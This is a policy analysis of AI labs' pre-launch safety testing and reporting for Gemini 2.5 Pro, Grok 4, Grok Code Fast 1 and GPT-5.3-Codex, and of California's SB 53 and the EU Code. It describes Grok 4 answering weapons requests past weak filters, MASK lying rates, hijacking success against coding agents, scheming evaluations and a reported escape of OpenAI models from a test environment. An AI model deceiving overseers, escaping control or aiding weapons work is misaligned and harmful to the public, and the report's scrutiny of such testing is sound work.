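Part of the increase over older models may come from the extra attempts Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the June report, a challenge counted as solved if any one attempt succeeded. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 30 and 50 attempts at each challenge and the other models between 10 and 30. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on any one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 40% with 10 attempts and 92% with 50. More attempts are better for judging danger, since attackers can try as often as they like, and the higher June scores are probably closer to what the model could do.

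Under Google's framework, an alert requires the company to draw up a response plan but does not stop a launch. In this case the plan was to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. So if Google had finished the cyber tests before 25 March, it would probably have launched the model anyway. But for weeks the public used the model without knowing that it had crossed one of Google's warning levels. In May Google was still "putting in place" its response plan, which is weak evidence that the plan was not ready at launch.

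For the 6 May version, Google reran only a subset of the cyber tests. In the other three areas, it argued that the new version was unlikely to reach a capability threshold because the March version had stayed below the alert thresholds. OpenAI had similarly argued that o1's late changes were too small to matter. Google's argument is stronger because it rested on a rule that Google had explained, and because Google retested the one area where it could no longer rely on that rule.

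The evidence on weapons was less complete. Google used multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, reasoning that a model that can't answer them is less likely to be able to cause severe harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on all of these benchmarks, and a high score can't rule out that ability, so Google had to rely on experts who posed open-ended questions and judged the answers. Its own staff did this for biological, radiological and nuclear risks but left chemistry to outside testers. If those testers had only the version of 6 May, as the June report suggests, Google launched the March version without any open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks.

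The results on machine learning research changed the most between documents. In the text of the May card, Google put the model at roughly 10% to 30% of human expert performance on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take a person several hours. In the same edition, Google corrected the summary figure to an average of 0.73, where 1 is the score of a good human solution, after recalculating it with the method used by METR, the benchmark's creator. By June, the model's best runs had scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. Most of this change probably came from the June scoring method, which took the best of many runs.

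Google still found that the model had not reached the alert threshold. It said it had set the threshold above human performance because RE-Bench tasks are short and need little background, which makes them especially easy for AI systems. The argument is reasonable, but Google had published neither it nor the threshold before the launch. Outsiders have only the company's word that it set the threshold before seeing the score.

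### Outside testers

In April, Fortune asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google didn't answer, although the UK institute had tested earlier generations of Gemini. In August, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the UK institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the institute received the model only after its release on 25 March, so it could not have influenced the decision to launch.

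Google gave TIME no dates for the other three. According to the June report, the outside testers focused on the 6 May version, released 42 days after the launch, and did not test the final version. They had "a number of weeks" with it through AI Studio, Google's site for developers. They could turn the safety filters down or off, but no further than any other user of the site could. OpenAI, by contrast, had tested a special version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous questions.

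Google didn't say in the report which group did what, but it summarised their findings:

- One group looked for scheming and sabotage. It found that the model was about as capable of scheming as other models, but not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.
- Testers of hacking skills built simulated company networks with realistic flaws and defences. They found a marked improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro.
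- For chemical and biological weapons, experts played malicious actors with a mission, a budget and a deadline, and used the model to draw up a plan. Graders then judged whether the plan was scientifically and logistically feasible. The model gave accurate detail in some scenarios, but its steps were too broad to enable an attacker.
- On radiological and nuclear risks, another group found the answers accurate but without enough technical detail to act on.

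These findings support Google's own ratings, and the exercise with role-played attackers was more realistic than a multiple-choice test. But the groups gave their data to Google, whose experts rated the severity of each output and decided whether it crossed a threshold, so the report gives outsiders Google's summary of independent work. The findings also concern a later version of the model than the one that hundreds of millions of people could use in March.

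### What Google had finished by 25 March

Google published its results late, and the British institute tested the model after the launch. Nobody outside the company knows whether Google had finished its own dangerous capability evaluations before releasing it.

Bankston saw two possibilities when the first card came out. One was that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the launch and still hadn't finished in mid-April. The other was that it had finished but had a new policy of withholding the results until every Google user could get the model. TIME's account makes the second a little less likely, since Google had by then opened the model to all free users of the app. Google may have had another policy on timing, such as Doshi's.

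Google's statements don't settle whether its dangerous capability tests came before the release. On 2 April its spokesperson told Fortune that it had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. Both are tests of ordinary safety, such as whether a model follows content rules, and Google treats them as separate from the tests in its Frontier Safety Framework. In the model card of 16 April, Google included the framework's tests in a list of evaluations it said it had conducted before release. This is its clearest claim that the dangerous capability tests came first. But in the 9 May edition Google dropped the words "prior to release" and moved the framework's tests to a separate section.

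An editor may have changed the wording for reasons unrelated to dates. Google could have spent the 12 days between the first card and the expanded one writing up old results or finishing new ones. The statements make it likely that Google had run at least some of the framework's tests before launch, but they are too vague to show that it had run all of them or that anyone had seen the cyber alert.

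It is also unclear how much the results could have affected the release decision. Google wrote in both cards that its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, had reviewed the assurance results and "made release decisions". In the June report, it described the council's role as informing release decisions. Google did not give a date in either description, or say whether the council had the results of the dangerous capability tests.

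### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August, 157 days after the launch, the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty British parliamentarians from several parties had signed it, including former defence secretary Des Browne and digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The group's volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask for signatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories. The group's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that it had singled out Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London, and that other companies also appeared to have broken their promises.

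The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They wrote of the "experimental" label that a model which anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for safety reports on future models, and state for each release which governments and outside groups were testing it, and when.

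The letter was right about the label but left out part of what Google had published. It described a "minimal" card that had appeared after a month. That card had appeared after 22 days, and by late April Google had replaced it with one that contained results. The June report, which summarized the outside tests, had also been public for more than two months by the time of the letter. The complaint about outside testers was better founded, because Google had still not published their names or the dates of their work.

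The charge that Google broke the Seoul commitments is stronger on transparency than on testing. Companies had agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing their models, and Google did not answer when Fortune asked about this directly in April. On testing, the commitments call for outside evaluators before deployment only "as appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to the company.

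Google rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". Google also stood by its testing and reporting processes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). UK AISI had indeed tested the model. But the spokesperson described these checks as part of the "development process", while Google also told TIME that UK AISI received the model only after its public release.

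Google had by then shown that it could hold a model back for more testing. A blog post also titled *Gemini 2.5* had announced Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google said it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" because Deep Think was "defining the frontier". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) followed on 1 August. Google had described Gemini 2.5 Pro in much the same way in March without taking the extra time, though by the summer it had a stronger reason for caution, because the cyber alert meant that the next model might cross a threshold. For its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, Google published both the model card and a separate document on dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), in November.

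## July 2025 to April 2026: Grok 4 and the reports that followed it

Google published its results on Gemini 2.5 Pro late and in pieces. Elon Musk's company xAI launched its flagship model, Grok 4, with no safety results and no word on whether any would follow. Musk presented it in a livestream late on 9 July 2025, and users could access it immediately, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). He called it "Ph.D. level in everything", and xAI said it had the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

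### Critics and a denial

On 8 July, the day before Grok 4 launched, an earlier version of Grok began posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, but by then safety researchers at rival companies were asking what it had tested. Al-Sibai collected their posts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. He called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and complained that it had published no system card or dangerous capability results.

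Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". He said that Google and OpenAI also had problems with their safety reports but that, unlike xAI, they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and wrote down what they found.

Both men had an interest in criticising a rival, but anyone could check that xAI had published no card. Marks could not have known whether xAI had run any tests. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said it was "false" that the company had done no dangerous capability evaluations, but he gave no results, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed or would be published.

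Hendrycks was well placed to know, so xAI had probably run some tests by mid-July. His statement does not specify which tests xAI ran, which checkpoint it used, whether the results came before 9 July, or whether anyone consulted them before the launch.

xAI also had no finished safety framework to apply. It had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and in February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft framework and said an updated version would follow within three months. The final version took more than six months. The draft was for future models "not currently in development", so it didn't cover Grok 4, whose training xAI later said began around September 2024. xAI therefore launched Grok 4 with no published rule about which results would have stopped the launch.

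### The card of 20 August

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, which makes the publication lag 42 days, nearly twice Google's 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI had removed the model's safeguards for the dangerous capability tests, as OpenAI and others do. It found the most cause for concern in biology, where it wrote that Grok 4's expert-level abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines".

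The scores below are for the version that xAI sells to developers. The last three come from xAI's November card for Grok 4.1, which includes results for both models.

| Test | Grok 4 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (VCT) | 60% | 22% |
| Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol (BioLP-Bench) | 47% | 38% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology (WMDP) | 87% | 61% |
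| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | 83% | 43% |
| Working out why a protocol failed (ProtocolQA) | 76% | 79% |
| Planning genetic cloning (CloningScenarios) | 45% | 60% |
| Reading figures in biology papers (FigQA) | 29% | 77% |

The version in xAI's consumer apps scored even higher on the virology test, at 71%. The later results are less alarming, because Grok 4 fell below the human baseline on all three added tests, two of them by a wide margin. The tests also measure knowledge and reasoning on paper, and xAI reported no trial of whether novices could do more in biology with Grok 4 than without it. xAI noted that a high score shows a greater capability to enable weapons development, not necessarily a greater risk. Still, before a launch, a company would want to look at a score nearly three times that of expert virologists.

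Grok 4 solved 43% of the 40 cybersecurity challenges in Cybench, the benchmark that the US institute had used on o1. xAI based its conclusion on other evidence, "third-party testing" that put the model below a human professional at carrying out complete attacks. xAI doesn't name the testers. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the first version of the card credited the UK AI Security Institute, and xAI removed the name a day or two later without changing the date on the card. There may be a harmless explanation, but the change left readers without a named tester to ask about the claim.

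xAI ran no radiological or nuclear tests. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information, so models are unlikely to have learned it, and that they also monitor the materials closely. This is probably right for now, though it is an argument about the world in general and would apply just as well to a much stronger model.

### Which safeguards were in place in July

xAI concluded that Grok 4 presented a low risk "with these mitigations", so its case depended on the safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why this matters. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or that it is safe in spite of having them. The essay describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as having all moved to the second argument for biology. A company that relies on it needs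 working safeguards on the day of the launch.

In the card, xAI described safety training, a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation) telling Grok 4 to refuse seriously harmful requests, and filters that block questions about biological and chemical weapons. xAI said it had deployed the biological filters because of the model's strong results in biology, so the test did change the product. But xAI gave no date for the change and said only that the system prompt was in place "as of this writing".

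The most detailed evidence from July is *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong by an outside user who tested Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July. The tester avoided jailbreaks and mostly just asked, sometimes adding that the request was for educational purposes. The post gives seven examples of requests that Grok 4 complied with, covering two nerve agents, an illegal drug, extremist propaganda, a nuclear weapon, growing plague bacteria, and suicide. In several cases, the model's displayed reasoning identified the request as dangerous or illegal before the model answered.

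The tester updated the post twice. By 15 July, xAI had installed simple keyword filters, apparently for chemical, biological and self-harm questions, but they didn't stop any of the methods the post described. On 16 July, the tester spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff and could see no further changes.

One person with an account can show that a safeguard fails, because a single clear failure is enough. The post doesn't establish how often Grok 4 refused, since the tester didn't say how many requests had failed, and it doesn't systematically compare Grok 4 with other models. The tester also didn't check whether the instructions would have worked, and didn't cover advanced biological weapons, the area where the August results were most worrying.

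Even so, the July findings are hard to reconcile with the card, in which xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests and at most 1% when users added a jailbreak. At a rate of 1%, a tester would need about 700 requests on average to collect seven answers, which is a lot for one person in two days. xAI may have measured the model after adding the new system prompt, or its test set may have contained only requests with clear criminal intent, which would leave out a question asked "for educational purposes", or both.

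AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 still answered a direct request about making a nerve agent after the card came out, but stopped within about a week. This suggests that xAI was still adding, or at least repairing, safeguards at the end of August.

xAI considered Grok 4 capable enough to help with a biological weapon and argued that refusals and filters made it safe. In the first days after launch, those safeguards mostly didn't work or didn't exist. Some readers of the July post thought it was beside the point. One commented that a model's danger depends on its abilities, and that teaching it to refuse ugly requests has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe. That is a reasonable view of the largest risks, and it would be a good defence for a company that, unlike xAI, considered its model too weak to help with a weapon.

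### The 50% limit and Grok Code Fast 1

On the same day as the card, xAI published the final version of its safety framework, the *Risk Management Framework* (2025). It sets two numerical limits for deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. xAI chose MASK because it thinks a tendency to deceive raises the risk of people losing control of a model.

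MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers first put the model in a situation where lying would be useful, then ask for its belief in a neutral setting, and count a lie when the first answer contradicts the second. In one example that AI Lab Watch quotes, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

A limit of 50% lies is generous, especially because evasive answers and refusals don't count as lies. A model could pass with 49% lies and far fewer than 51% honest answers. Grok 4's lie rate was 43%. AI Lab Watch reports that Grok 2, an older model, gave 63% lies, 14% honest answers and 23% evasive or other responses.

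A fast model for writing software was the first to test the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives the model's rate of lying on MASK as 71.9%. xAI thought its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer everything that didn't show clear criminal intent. It released the model anyway, writing that the results did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and xAI didn't expect wide use as a general assistant. The card doesn't mention the limit xAI had published six days earlier.

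The reason is partly convincing. Whether a model makes things up for a tourist is weak evidence about the code it writes. Even AI Lab Watch, a harsh critic of the limit, thought MASK was almost irrelevant to catastrophic risk, so breaking the limit probably didn't make the launch dangerous.

But xAI had weakened its reason earlier in the same card by explaining that it ran nearly all of Grok 4's tests on the new model because people could also use it for general chat. Exempting a coding model from a rule about losing control is also odd, since coding agents edit files and run commands. The hijacking test, in which outsiders try to turn the model from its task to a harmful one, is more relevant to such agents. The outsiders succeeded 26.9% of the time against Grok Code Fast 1, compared with 2% against Grok 4. The framework set no limit for that test.

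The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) reported the breach around the end of September. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told the outlet it was concerning that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". xAI could have cited a clause near the end of the framework, which says the expected benefits of some types of release could outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies, but it didn't do so in the card. Invoking the clause would have made the 50% limit one that the company could set aside after seeing the score.

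The public could also use the model before the card appeared. According to Weights & Biases' *xAI unveils grok-code-fast-1*, xAI quietly released it under the codename "sonic" the week before announcing it, and used the feedback to improve it. OpenAI had done much the same with GPT-4.1. Some developers were therefore probably using Grok Code Fast 1 at about the time xAI published the limit that the model broke.

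### Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20

xAI did publish cards for its next models, and sooner. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for customers of its cloud service, gives 47% on MASK for a cheaper version of Grok 4. The two main releases after it were Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

| Model | Date of card | Public access by that date | Lies on MASK | Successful hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | For 42 days | 43% | 2% |
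| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | Since the previous week, under a codename | 71.9% | 26.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Already in xAI's apps | 49% and 46% | 5% and 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Already in xAI's apps | 27% | 33% |

The pairs of figures for Grok 4.1 are for the versions with and without extended reasoning. In both later cards, xAI described the model as publicly available at the time of writing but didn't give the first day of access, so the cards alone don't show whether users waited hours or weeks for them. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists 14 April as the model's release date on that service, a week after the card, so customers there could read the card before using the model.

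xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) puts the reasoning version one point below the limit. With 1,000 questions, a score of 49% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a second run could easily have come out above 50%. A company that took the limit as a serious boundary would want to know which side the model was really on. xAI reported that honesty training had lowered the rate, but it was still worse than Grok 4's.

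In this card, xAI also corrected its account of Grok 4's refusal tests. It had said that it tested Grok 4 with thousands of requests in six languages, but a mistake in the settings had limited those tests to English. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests with extended reasoning and 5% without it. The near-zero figures that xAI had published for Grok 4 therefore covered only English requests, which xAI hadn't noticed at the time. It deserves credit for reporting the error.

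Grok 4.1's card was also the first with figures that can be roughly compared with the framework's other limit, 1 in 20. xAI's filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When the questions included an attempt to trick the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. The model may refuse some of what gets past the filter, so the whole system could still have met the limit. The framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies only to plain questions, and a real attacker would be unlikely to ask only those.

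xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is the most careful of the series about versions. Unless otherwise stated, the results come from the final deployed checkpoint, while outside evaluators had an early snapshot, on which they tested refusals and looked for deception and scheming. xAI did not publish what they found. The fall in lying to 27% looks like real progress, though xAI used a modified version of MASK this time, which makes the comparison with 2025 less exact.

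In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI repeated almost word for word a statement from the Grok 4.1 card that the model did worse than the human baseline on figure reading and genetic cloning. This was true of Grok 4.1, but Grok 4.20 scored 67% on cloning, above the human baseline of 60% and well up from Grok 4's 45%. The error raises doubts about how closely anyone read the biology results.

### Late paperwork, or tests without a say

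The kinder reading of the Grok 4 case is that xAI tested the model properly but was slow to write up the results. Hendrycks's statement supports this. So does the Grok 4.1 card, in which xAI described its "pre-deployment safety testing" as largely similar to the testing in Grok 4's card, implying that the Grok 4 tests also came before deployment. Most of those tests were public question sets that a company can run quickly, so xAI had little reason to delay them.

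If xAI had the biology scores before the 9 July launch, it knew that Grok 4 far outscored expert virologists on one test and still released the model with safeguards that an ordinary user could get past by asking. If the scores came later, they could not have affected the launch. xAI may have had filters ready and believed that they worked, but then it had not tested them well enough to notice that they didn't. In each case, the dangerous capability evaluations didn't delay Grok 4's release until its safeguards were good enough.

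The launch of Grok 4 therefore better fits the harsher reading, that the tests had no role in the decision, though nobody outside xAI has seen how the company made that decision. xAI did use the biology results afterwards to justify its filters. Grok Code Fast 1 is stronger evidence for the harsher reading, because xAI launched it when it already had a written limit and a test score for the release checkpoint far above that limit. xAI published the score. No one at the company had a stated duty to object. The August framework provides for "risk owners" but names no person or committee with the power to stop a release.

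The written rules have since become stricter but vaguer. The December 2025 version (xAI, 2025) kept the two limits and the clause about benefits, and added that reviews before deployment would include benchmark results and the effectiveness of safeguards. The version in force since 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) makes evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use", the company's clearest promise to make release depend on testing, but no longer contains the 50% and 1 in 20 limits.

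Eight days later the company, by then using the name SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5. Musk compared it to Anthropic's Opus models in a post quoted in Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). Forkast reported that the model had shipped without a model card or any safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI did publish a card for Grok 4.5, but said the card's primary purpose was to detail the model's capabilities so that customers can see where it is most useful.

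## January to September 2026: Publication becomes a legal duty

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety report on each new frontier model no later than launch day. In February, critics began accusing companies of breaking the law, not just their promises. Most of these complaints were about what a company had to do with its test results and which model the results described, rather than about late reports. The California rule was in force when SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July, and EU regulators gained the power to enforce a comparable rule in August.

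### Deadlines in California and the EU

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a broader bill the year before. SB 53 covers general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company with such a model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. For each launch, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

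Under California law, a model is deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. The law has no exception for previews or experiments, so Google would have owed the public a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 if the rule had applied then and the model was above the size limit. Releases under a codename, such as GPT-4.1's two weeks on OpenRouter, are harder to classify, because a company could argue that it was collecting feedback to evaluate the model.

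In the EU, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the deadline. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission then checks mainly whether they follow the Code.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Report due | Before or at launch | By launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
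| Who receives it | The public | The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator |
| Assessment before launch | As the company's own framework provides | A full risk assessment |
| Bar on launching | Only what the company's own framework contains | No launch unless the company finds the risks acceptable |
| Enforcement | By the Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | By the AI Office, since 2 August 2026 |

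A company can use the 15-business-day grace period only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, and it must send an interim report without delay. That report gives the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable and explains how it decided to launch, but it can leave out the test results. The AI Office may therefore read a company's conclusion three weeks before it sees the evidence. Without public holidays, 15 business days come to 21 calendar days, one fewer than Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

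Signatories have to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and the Code sets no deadline for publishing it.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 for new models and 2 August 2027 for existing ones, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that the wait for new models had ended. Of the launches that critics disputed in 2026, only GPT-6 Astra's came after 2 August.

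### What a deadline leaves open

Under California's SB 53, a company still meets the publication deadline if its executives commit to a launch before they have the test results, as long as it publishes a full system card on launch day. The law requires the report to include the release date, but not the dates of the tests or the launch decision. It therefore addresses late publication but does much less about launch decisions made before the test results are in.

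SB 53 addresses the problem indirectly by requiring a company's framework to describe how it reviews its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy". If a company wrote that its leaders see all results before deciding, an earlier decision would violate the framework and therefore the law. But the company chooses the wording, and outsiders would probably learn of a breach only from someone inside. SB 53 protects employees who disclose one, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

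The Code comes much closer to making release depend on a finished assessment. Signatories must set measurable risk levels and add a safety margin, for example to allow for abilities that testers failed to draw out. If a deliberate change to a model undermines their case that it is safe enough, they must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. They may reuse parts of older assessments that are "still appropriate", so a company could still make the kind of argument OpenAI made about o1's checkpoints. Each company still decides whether its risks are acceptable, but it must explain that decision to a regulator.

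The quality of the frameworks therefore matters, especially in California, because a company can comply fully with a weak one while committing to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

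The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers weeks before the signing, calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it prescribes no particular standards. To meet objections, the bill's sponsors had dropped independent audits planned from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reports policy writer Dean Ball's argument for this restraint, which is that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason not to write test scores into a statute, but it doesn't explain why nobody outside a company should check whether it followed its own rules.

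### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026 and published the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* with it. The card described this as the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

Within days the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Nolan (2026) covered the accusation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a "High" cybersecurity rating calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI launched the model without these safeguards.

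OpenAI answered that the safeguards were required only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests. OpenAI's internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

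Critics rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. She adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The Midas Project also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

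OpenAI's reading makes sense as engineering. A model that loses its way after an hour has little chance to sabotage anything, so a company might reasonably save its strictest controls for models that can work for days. But OpenAI treated uncertainty differently in the two halves of its decision. It rated the model "High" in cybersecurity even though it couldn't show that the model had reached that level. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it relied on proxy tests to conclude that it didn't need the extra safeguards, which made the "High" rating less burdensome.

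This dispute differs from those over GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro because the tests were finished and the card came out on time. But OpenAI had no settled rule about what the result required. It gave its narrower reading in the same card as the rating, so outsiders can't tell whether it had always read the rule that way. OpenAI could easily have changed the framework openly, because SB 53 lets a company make a material change as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

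OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models it used internally on a large scale.

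### Deep Think, a week before Gemini 3.1 Pro

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, Gemini's reasoning mode. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

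According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests of that model applied. When the Midas Project asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, so the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

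Her inference is plausible, but the benchmark scores are weak evidence for it. Deep Think uses extra computation on each answer, so it would probably have beaten Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary score even if both ran on the same model. The timing of the two releases is better evidence. Google's two answers are compatible if it ran more tests than it thought its framework required, but Gallagher gives no scores or dates for the additional tests, so nobody outside Google can tell which model they covered.

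Google had given the first Deep Think its own tests and model card in 2025, which suggests that it considered the mode different enough at the time to need separate results.

If Gallagher is right, the publication lag was seven days, shorter than for most of the disputed launches of 2024 and 2025. Google's first answer is more troubling than the delay, because anyone who accepted it would have believed that the results for Gemini 3 Pro described the model in use. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each company explains in its own framework how it decides what qualifies.

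### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic had made the firmest promise about how it would respond to a bad test result. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model reached a given level of capability, the company would put matching safeguards in place or pause. Anthropic supported SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which the law did not cover.

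In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, which dropped the commitment to pause if the company couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky's remark about pressure to find that models lack dangerous capabilities was part of his explanation for the change. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while rivals carried on.

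One argument for the new policy, drawn from Karnofsky's account, is that testers should find it easier to report a dangerous ability truthfully if a bad score no longer threatens their company's business. GPT-5.3-Codex may be an example. OpenAI rated it "High" without definitive evidence, at a time when that rating didn't prevent a launch.

The drawback is that a truthful result then has no fixed consequence. Anthropic can still hold back a model, but it decides case by case, after seeing the score and with competitors close behind. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, arguing that investors and computing suppliers would not tolerate promises that cut into returns.

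The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they favoured having the option to slow down or pause, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

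SB 53 could not have prevented any of this. The law bound Anthropic to its compliance framework, which did not include the pause. Even if it had, Anthropic could have removed the pause by publishing the change and a reason for it.

### The risk tiers OpenAI left out

In May 2026 OpenAI also separated its legal framework from its main one. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. OpenAI still calls the older Preparedness Framework, the subject of the February dispute, the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law.

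The new document covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It sets out three tiers of increasing danger for most of these risks.

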